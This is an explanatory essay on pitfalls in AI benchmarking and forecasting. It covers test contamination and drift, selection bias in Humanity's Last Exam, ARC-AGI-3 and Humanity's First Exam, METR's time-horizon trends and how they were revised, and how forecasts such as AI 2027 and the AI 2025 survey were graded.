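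Later work is more cautious about what a gap proves. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a gap could come from memorisation, but also from an imperfect match between the tests or from training that suits GSM8K's style. The paper proposes training a simple classifier, without using the language model, to tell the two tests' questions apart. If the classifier does much better than guessing, the tests differ in some way the human annotators missed.

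Gaps in scores can also be due to chance. GSM-Symbolic, another benchmark based on GSM8K, changes details such as the names and numbers in the problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated its comparison and found a statistically significant difference in only 40% of the models. For example, one of Google's Gemma models fell from 31.0% to 22.8%, but when researchers test many models, one could easily show a drop of that size by chance.

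Rewording has had a larger effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions lowered six models' scores by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The models evidently relied on familiar wording to some extent, but the reworded questions may also be less clear than the originals.

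A new test does not stay new for long. To test commercial models, Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies that ran them and trust those companies not to train on it. They also promised to publish the problems by June 2025. The GSM1k leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Math*, has been out of use since January 2025, according to its notice.

### Questions written by a language model

Writing a thousand problems by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write or reword them. This can remove the drop in scores after the training cutoff, even when the source material was available for training.

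In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from 1,098 of them into 1,643 questions, each with a single answer that takes several steps to reach. Eight models with cutoffs inside this period then answered the questions. On average, they scored 2.19 points higher on material from after their cutoffs than on material from before (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

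The researchers then removed important terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. This time the scores went down after the cutoff.

| Model | Physics questions by o4-mini, before → after cutoff | Fill-in-the-blank questions, before → after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36.8% → 40.5% | 49.7% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.6% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
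| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3% → 16.8% | 34.2% → 32.7% |

These drops are small, although three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on blanks from an older set of papers. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of rewording, because filling a blank in an abstract mostly tests recall, while answering a question about a theorem requires reasoning.

The experiment with LiveCodeBench is more convincing because the underlying task stayed the same. o4-mini rewrote the descriptions of 400 problems so that the original solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the newer problems in their original wording, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. Rewriting had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions about events from Wikipedia, where it reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.59 to 4.99 points.

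Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, to test whether a model can be exposed to source papers without showing a drop in accuracy after its training cutoff. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data, made a fill-in-the-blank question from each, and had a language model write another. They then estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents had influenced OLMo 2's answers. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper was the most influential document in 77.5% of cases and always among the top three. For the questions written by a language model, it ranked first in 17.5% of cases and in the top three in 25%. This is a large difference, though it comes from only 40 papers.

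The absence of a drop in score is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the material. The model may have trained on the source but failed to match it to the new wording. In that case, the exposure may not have raised the score much, and rewriting the questions may even partly remedy leakage.

But a flat result can also hide a leak. If memory adds 5 points on the earlier questions and the later questions are easier by 5 points, the two scores will be equal. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suspect that a change in difficulty explains why their models improved after the cutoff, since newer preprints may contain more trivial results. They do not treat the absence of a drop as proof that a model is uncontaminated, and Zhang and Stadie have proved that a before-and-after gap alone cannot measure leakage.

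### Drift in the questions

Test questions change over time for reasons unrelated to leakage. Contest organisers may set harder problems, and writers take up new subjects. Thomas and colleagues studied how quickly this drift makes old test results less useful. They ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions, covering areas such as medicine, patents, court cases and software security. They used each model's score on one year's questions to predict its score on questions from a later year. The prediction error grew steadily as the gap between the two years widened.

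Evaluators usually pool questions from all dates into a single score. When Thomas and colleagues predicted the next year's score from the average of all earlier years, they were off by 3.1 points on average. Using only the most recent year reduced the error to 2.0 points. Pooling can also preserve an outdated ranking. In one dataset, models sorted preprints by subject from their titles. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest historical average for all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, but a version of Qwen3 32B was the best model in 10 of them.

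Recent scores helped more on LiveCodeBench, in a separate analysis of the public results for 28 models. The researchers predicted each model's score on the next month's problems. Predictions based on the historical average were off by 15.5 points, while those based on the latest month's score were off by 8.5 points, which is 45.1% less.

Contamination could explain part of this improvement, because the historical average includes problems from before a model's cutoff, which the model may have memorised. Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only months after each model's cutoff, for both the history and the predicted month. The latest score still gave a 39.0% lower error than the historical average. If the stated cutoffs are correct, memorised problems can't explain this lower error.

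Another experiment found drift over a period that contained no cutoff. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models judged whether Reddit posts with pictures were true or fake. The posts were from 2012 to 2019, long before the models' August 2024 cutoff, yet both models did substantially better on the later ones. Drift can also lower scores on newer material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did better on questions about more recent news but worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers. Drift can therefore hide a leak in one dataset and look like a leak in another.

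Splitting LiveCodeBench's problems at random to test a forecasting method would let the method use scores from 2025 to "predict" results for 2023. The same is true of any data that span a period of time.

A date split prevents this, but a model can score lower on the later questions because they are harder or its knowledge is out of date, as well as because it memorised the earlier ones. It helps to compare it with a model that could not have memorised either group, such as GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. If that model's score drops by the same amount, the questions have probably become harder.

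## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because current models fail them

If a benchmark's makers choose questions because current models get them wrong, the benchmark can contain outcome information even when the questions are newer than every model. The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The University of Sydney (2026) gives examples such as translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons supported by a certain hummingbird bone.

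Leading models already scored above 90% on older exams such as MMLU, which left little room to measure further progress. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* that those models would fail, so they used the models to screen candidate questions.

### How a question got into the exam

A contributor submitted a question with its answer, and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each tried it. If the question had no picture, o1-mini and o1-preview tried it too. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

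Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Experts then reviewed and refined those questions. The organisers settled on the final 2,500 in April 2025, after removing errors that readers had reported. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, they also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

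GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. At least one model had answered correctly in about 57,000 of the attempts, or about 81%. That figure can't be compared directly with a single model's score, and some attempts may have been reworded versions of the same question. Still, the low scores come from a small, deliberately chosen part of the experts' submissions.

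A forecaster who draws a trend from these first scores therefore starts from a result the organisers had already used to choose the questions. The trend's slope depends on its starting point, so the screening also affects the forecast.

### Apparent progress without a better model

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 500 hard candidate questions and a 50% chance of solving each of 500 easier ones, so its expected score is 30%. It tries each question once, and the organisers keep only those it fails. On average, they keep 450 hard questions and 250 easier ones.

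The model's recorded score on these 700 questions is 0%, because the organisers threw out everything it solved. If the same model takes the test again, its expected score is

(450 × 0.1 + 250 × 0.5) / 700 = 170 / 700 ≈ 24.3%

The model had been unlucky on many of the easier questions, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. Its score therefore rises even though the model is no better than before. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If its successor scores 30% and a chart puts the old model at 0%, about 24 of the 30 points would appear without any improvement.

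The comparison is still unfair after a rerun, because the test contains more of the questions that are hard for this particular model, and different questions may be hard for another model. Every model in the table below would score 30% on the original 1,000 questions.

| Model taking the 700-question test | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Original model, as recorded during selection | 0% |
| Original model, rerun | 24.3% |
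| New model with a 30% chance on every question | 30.0% |
| New model with a 50% chance on the hard questions and 10% on the others | 35.7% |

The last model gains more than 11 points on the original without being better overall. A later model that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the original gets no such advantage.

Screening with several models lets fewer questions through by luck. If six models, each with the original model's chance of answering correctly, all had to fail a question independently, few of the easier questions would survive, and a rerun would score about 11%. This is closer to what happened with Humanity's Last Exam, where the screening models scored in single digits on the finished test. Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which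 introduced a set of abstract puzzles, likewise doesn't treat scores below 5% as meaningful.

DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the screening, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, only slightly more than o1's 8.0% on the full exam. This suggests the screening did not put o1 at a large disadvantage, though the two models may have shared many weaknesses.

### Why wrong answer keys survive

A model can also fail a question because the official answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The screening removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. All 50 faulty questions stay, because a correct answer never matches the key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240). OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 failed was similarly biased towards faulty tasks.

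The exam's expert reviewers could miss such errors because they did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and outside experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without pictures. It found that published research contradicted 29% of the official answers (±3.7 percentage points). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that research supported about 50% of the answers and that about 20% depended on interpretation.

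Phan and colleagues then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as wrong, so part of the gap between the two audits comes from the rule for counting errors. They estimate a rate of 15.4% for the public exam as a whole. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

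None of these audits covered the questions the models had screened out, so they can't show how much of the error rate is due to screening. Question writers are also more likely to make mistakes on very hard questions, even without screening.

Several repaired versions of the exam now exist. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes a smaller set of questions that FutureHouse has vetted. The exam's organisers launched HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) independently checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified*. A score on a repaired version doesn't belong on the same trend line as a score on the original, because correcting the answer key can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

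Errors in the answer key also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly, as unfair tests do on SWE-bench Verified. If 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, the limit is about 85%.

### The forecast of 50% by the end of 2025

When the exam came out in early 2025, Phan and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of the year. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the highest score was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, six weeks after the year ended, achieved by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

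The forecast has no exact Brier score because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. It would score 0.09 if "plausible" meant a 30% chance, 0.25 if it meant 50%, and 0.49 if it meant 70%. Even so, it was a good guess about the size of the change, given that the first scores were below 10%. Reaching 50% was also harder than it sounds, because with 15.4% of the answers wrong, a model would need to solve about 59% of the questions that had correct answers.

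The forecast didn't specify a test setup. A model may do better with web search, or on the questions without pictures, so a forecaster should say in advance which score will count.

Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 46.44%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 44.32%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.20%. The list predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best score today is probably higher. The rise from 8% to more than 46% is far too large for regression to the mean to explain, especially as the 8% already came from a rerun.

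### ARC-AGI-3: environments that people can solve

Benchmark makers can also select tasks by testing them on people. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. It tested 414 games and used 135.

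The formal rules allowed random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they did not require any language model to fail. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states the design goal as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation used early trials with AI systems to check its design. The designers could therefore still favour games that exploited the weaknesses of current models, even without screening each game.

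Selection affects the human result too. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the environments, but it sent the ones they couldn't solve back to the developers. An environment counts towards that 100% even if only two of ten people solved it, so the figure is not a typical person's score.

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These numbers are not the share of environments solved. A level's score depends on the number of actions the model needs compared with a strong human player:

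(human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a human gets 25% for the level. Later levels also count for more, so completing only the first of an environment's five levels at the human pace earns one fifteenth of the points, or 6.7%. Opus 4.6 would reach 0.50% by doing that in about one in 13 environments and completing nothing else.

The launch scores also depended on the setup. The official test gives every model the same short prompt and no harness, which is supporting software that can help a model keep track of earlier moves or run code. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one environment. On another, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. A model that scores near zero may therefore have abilities that a different setup would bring out.

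By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. The best standard score rose from 0.50% to 79% in about eight months. Measuring the rise to 100% instead would include the effect of changing the setup.

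Models could still have improved by training on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the puzzles' number code for colours although its prompt never mentioned the code. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation deliberately made the private environments different from the public ones, but it can't see what developers train on.

### Humanity's First Exam: easy questions with occasional failures

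In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google used model failures to build a test of very simple tasks. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

Five models tried each original question four times, and Kelly and colleagues kept the question if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This rule is much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If each answer independently had a 95% chance of being right, a question would still have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of passing. The variants also had to cause at least one failure in a panel enlarged to seven models.

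Four people then tried each original question, and Kelly and colleagues dropped its family if fewer than three answered correctly. Of the 251 families left, a quality audit removed 115 (46%) for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and variants that changed the task. Because the 46% covers more than wrong answers, it is not purely an error rate for the answer key, but it shows that many faults can remain after screening by both models and people, even when the questions are elementary.

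Kelly and colleagues reran four of the five original screening models on the finished test. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.6%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 64.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.0%, so a chart that used these reruns would start high. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, about 13 points above GPT-5.5, although some of that lead may come from the questions having been screened using GPT-5.5.

The test's main measure is consistency. A model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on this measure. Even a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 right only 85% of the time.

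Requiring one failure in 20 tries favours questions that models get wrong now and then, and these lower a consistency score the most. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not represent everyday questions. They point out that 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after they had finished collecting questions. Bad luck in the screening runs therefore cannot explain those models' errors, but weaknesses shared with older models could, and there is some sign of these. In families where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61% of all failed answers, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question.

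### How to keep the test hard and the trend fair

A benchmark built without any screening can be nearly useless from the start. The leading models answered at least 96% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly, even though its makers had looked for questions that models fail. A random sample of equally simple questions would probably produce almost no failures to measure. The evaluation group METR faces a related choice when it replaces its task suites as models improve. Selecting hard questions is reasonable for comparing future models, but it makes the first scores a poor starting point for a forecast.

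A looser filter reduces the distortion. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, accepted a question if no more than three of five models solved it. Suppose five models each have the same chance of solving each of the 1,000 questions in the example above as the original model did. This rule then gives a rerun score of about 28%, close to the 30% for the full pool. If all five had to fail, the rerun score would be 12%.

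Benchmark makers should also use one set of model answers to choose the questions and a new set to score the models. This removes the artificial 0%, but the models used for screening are still at a disadvantage, so forecasters should leave them out of the trend. Closely related models may need to be left out too, since a successor often has the same weaknesses.

The benchmark's makers can measure the remaining distortion if they keep the rejected questions. They could check the answers to a random sample of all submitted questions, run each new model on that sample, and publish the score next to the model's score on the hard questions. In the example, the original model and its equally able rivals would all score about 30% on such a sample, however much their scores differed on the 700 questions that survived.

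## METR's time horizons: fitting a trend with and without hindsight

Most benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a trend in them ends once models solve nearly everything. METR instead measures the length of the tasks an AI system can do, which has no such limit. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The AI itself usually works several times faster.

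### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, and the longest take about 30 hours. The trend comes from three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. METR sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, or at a researcher's estimate if there are none.
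2. Each model attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
3. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The curve in the second step is a logistic curve:

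P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

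### Two rates in one paper

For models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). For models from 2024 alone, it doubled every 104 days.

Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in the faster trend from 2024 and 2025, which was based on a handful of models and was hard to distinguish from noise. They extended both trends to the point where a model would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month (167 hours). The long-run trend reached that point in late 2029, while the faster trend put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. If the faster growth continued, they recommended a change-point test, which checks whether the slope of a trend has changed.

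METR chose the long-run line after looking at data. Its first measurements covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, and the doubling time was six months or three, depending on whether the 2023 models were included. METR then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. But every result it used was available in March 2025, so no outcome information leaked into its forecasts of later models.

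The accompanying blog post, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave a range of one to four doublings a year. It reported the seven-month doubling time in its summary but added that there were reasons to expect recent trends to predict better.

### The test after twenty months

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the horizons that different doubling times would have predicted, starting from a one-hour horizon in March 2025.

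| Doubling time | Predicted horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|
| 12 months (slow end of METR's range) | 3 hours |
| 7 months (long-run trend) | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 104 days (models from 2024) | 58 hours |
| 3 months (fast end of METR's range) | 102 hours |

The faster of the two published trends, the 104-day one, came closer. It was too high by a factor of about two, while the long-run trend was too low by a factor of almost four. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes a doubling every 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues give about 3.6 months, but the two figures can differ because a line fitted through many models need not pass through the first and last.

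The four-month line appears to fit best, but it was not one of the paper's two trends. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's "original plot", but the line in the March 2025 plot doubled every seven months. A rate near four months appears in METR's January 2026 revision, which used more models and different tasks. Anyone who draws a four-month line from March 2025 today is using a rate learned from the results the line is supposed to predict.

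METR published both trends in March 2025 without such hindsight, because nobody knew then which would do better. It deserves credit for showing that growth might be much faster than its main estimate. But quoting only the faster trend now and calling it METR's forecast would be wrong. METR's range of one to four doublings a year also allowed anything from 3 to 102 hours, so the result was very likely to fall within it. Without a probability for each trend, we can't tell how much a result of 27 hours should have surprised METR.

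### Choosing the start date afterwards

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision, shows how much the doubling time depends on the first model in the trend.

| Models included | Original suite (170 tasks) | Revised suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At these rates, the horizon on the revised suite grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year. An analyst who has seen the next year's results can pick whichever start date fits them and then find a reason for it, such as a new training method that arrived around that time. Even if the reason is true, the analyst has still used the results to choose the date.

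The change in slope was less obvious while it was happening. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not by much. Careful people could disagree even about a year that had already ended, since his figure for 2024 is well above the 104 days in METR's paper.

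Time horizons may have grown so quickly in 2024 partly because they are measured on a scale of task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Several leading models of 2024 had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. A forecaster who extended their growth rate to longer tasks could easily overshoot, as the 104-day trend did.

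Forecasters can reasonably use recent data to forecast 2027. They can also use a temporal split to test a rule for choosing the trend's start date on older models. But it is a mistake to backdate the new trend line and count its fit to 2026 data as a successful prediction.

### Measuring old models again

A trend can also change because the estimates for early models change. In the January revision, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, using the new suite and different software for running the tests.

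| Model | Original horizon | Revised horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon doubled about four times in the original estimates and almost six times in the revised ones. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, so one hour remains a reasonable starting point for the 20-month test.

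METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a smaller part to the new software. On the original tasks alone, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270.

A later correction moved the trend the other way. METR (2026) explains in a note on modelling assumptions that a mistake in the curve fitting had made the curves too shallow. The mistake tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Fixing it in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

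METR was right to publish these corrections, but using the revised history to claim that the faster trend was already visible in early 2025 is leakage. A forecaster at that time would have seen a time horizon of 8.5 minutes for GPT-4, not the revised 3.6 minutes.

### Replacing the tasks

For the revised suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It removed or changed tasks mainly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

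By then, METR knew how models had done on the old suite, and that knowledge can distort a trend in either direction. Adding tasks because current models fail them lowers those models' scores, as the screening for Humanity's Last Exam did. Looking for faults only in the tasks that the best model fails raises that model's score. METR's account does not suggest that it did either on purpose, but METR acknowledges that it changed the tasks without rigid selection criteria and that the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had been stricter with the 66 very short tasks in the original suite, whose writers had not seen any model's results when they wrote them.

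The choice of tasks seems to affect the growth rate more than errors in the human completion times do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats those times, including how it handles failed attempts and rough estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's change of task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%.

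A few tasks can greatly change a single model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on the tasks that METR had kept private. METR thinks the high scores were legitimate, because the gap came almost entirely from a few optimisation tasks, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. The gap also looks like a sign of contamination, since the descriptions and solutions of the other tasks were public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

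METR had to revise its old suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the revised suite. Without longer tasks, METR could have ruled out the seven-month trend but could not have distinguished a 27-hour horizon from a 58-hour one.

### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

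Forecasters who grade their own work are similarly tempted to use what they have learned since. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development by 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that, overall, the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in the scenario's first year. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%.

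For time horizons, the group gives three comparisons, all using the 80% horizon:

- Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the graph published in April 2025.
- That graph contained an error. Against a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, progress was 1.04 times as fast as predicted.
- If the group had used its newer model in April 2025, the figure would have fallen somewhere between 0.66 and 1.04.

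The published forecast's score is 0.66, because readers saw that graph. The 1.04 is a fair test of the April 2025 model, which already existed, but the group made that comparison after the error was discovered. The range for the newer model is not a forecasting score, because its builders could use results from after April 2025. Its better fit to 2025 is therefore no evidence that they would have predicted that year better. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the three figures, but someone who quotes only "on pace" would make a missed forecast look successful.

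Revised measurements affected the grades too. The group adjusted the 1.04 comparison for METR's new suite. It also graded the speed-up of AI research as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the starting point, the speed-up in early 2025. GPT-4's horizon was also revised.

The group also had to choose how to combine its grades. Averaging the grades of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group preferred to average by category, which gives a lower figure and makes its own forecast look worse. It published both results.

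A newer check is less favourable than the 1.04. According to the grading article, a central trajectory from the April 2025 model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The longest 50% horizon in METR's November results was 27 hours, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. The tasks differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than four times.

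### Keeping forecasts and tasks fixed

The simplest safeguard is to keep a dated copy of the forecast, with the data and code behind it. METR's results page shows the original and revised estimates side by side, with a dated list of changes, so a reader can work out roughly what a forecaster knew at a given time.

Replacing tasks does less harm if the old and new suites overlap in time. METR can run new models on the old suite until they solve nearly all of it, and run old models on the new suite to see how far their horizons shift. It has to run the old models while it still has access to them, and by January 2026 some were no longer publicly available. The revised long-run trend still uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

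Forecasters who publish several trends should attach a probability to each and name the task suite they will use to judge between them. Otherwise they can later point to whichever trend turns out to be most accurate.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows why the original numbers are worth keeping. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her 14 January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours, though measured on harder tasks, is close to her January median.

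## The AI 2025 survey: a result announced while forecasts were still open

A survey that stays open for weeks has no single as-of date. People answer it with different information, and the published median combines all their answers. Cotra's forecast for 2026, by contrast, has a date, so a reader can check what she could have known when she made it.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the AI 2025 survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part. They forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, and also answered questions about other topics, such as AI companies' revenue. The survey was a live test because nobody knew the results yet.

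On 20 December, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model. One of the survey's five benchmarks was FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. The previous best score was 2%. OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The survey's organisers put 24% on their form as their best guess at the score after allowing for what o3 cost to run.

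Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improving machine-learning programs | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Finding security flaws | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using ordinary computer programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
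| FrontierMath | Solving mathematics problems | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the AI starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's solution.

### Two groups behind the FrontierMath median

The forecast of 40% was close to the result of 40.7%, but Epoch AI reports in an appendix that the median before o3 was "around 30% below" the result and the median after o3 was about 10% too high. These figures must be percentage points, because a median 30% below the result in relative terms would be about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the early median.

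| When people answered | Best score so far | Median forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | about 10% | about 30 points too low |
| After o3 | 24% | about 50% | about 10 points too high |
| Both groups together | – | 40% | 0.7 points too low |

The combined median was around 40% because about twice as many people answered after the announcement as before it. Neither group's own median was close to that figure. If more of the respondents had answered in early December, the combined median would have been lower and the forecasters would have looked worse. The balance between the groups depended on chance factors such as publicity. For example, in the survey's last week, the forum user Jonas_ urged readers to submit their predictions before it closed.

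The announcement also revealed part of the outcome. The question asked for the best score by the end of 2025, so a score from December 2024 set a minimum, provided it held up. The best score rose by 38.7 points between the survey's opening and the end of 2025. The o3 announcement accounted for 22 of those points, which left the late group about 17 to predict.

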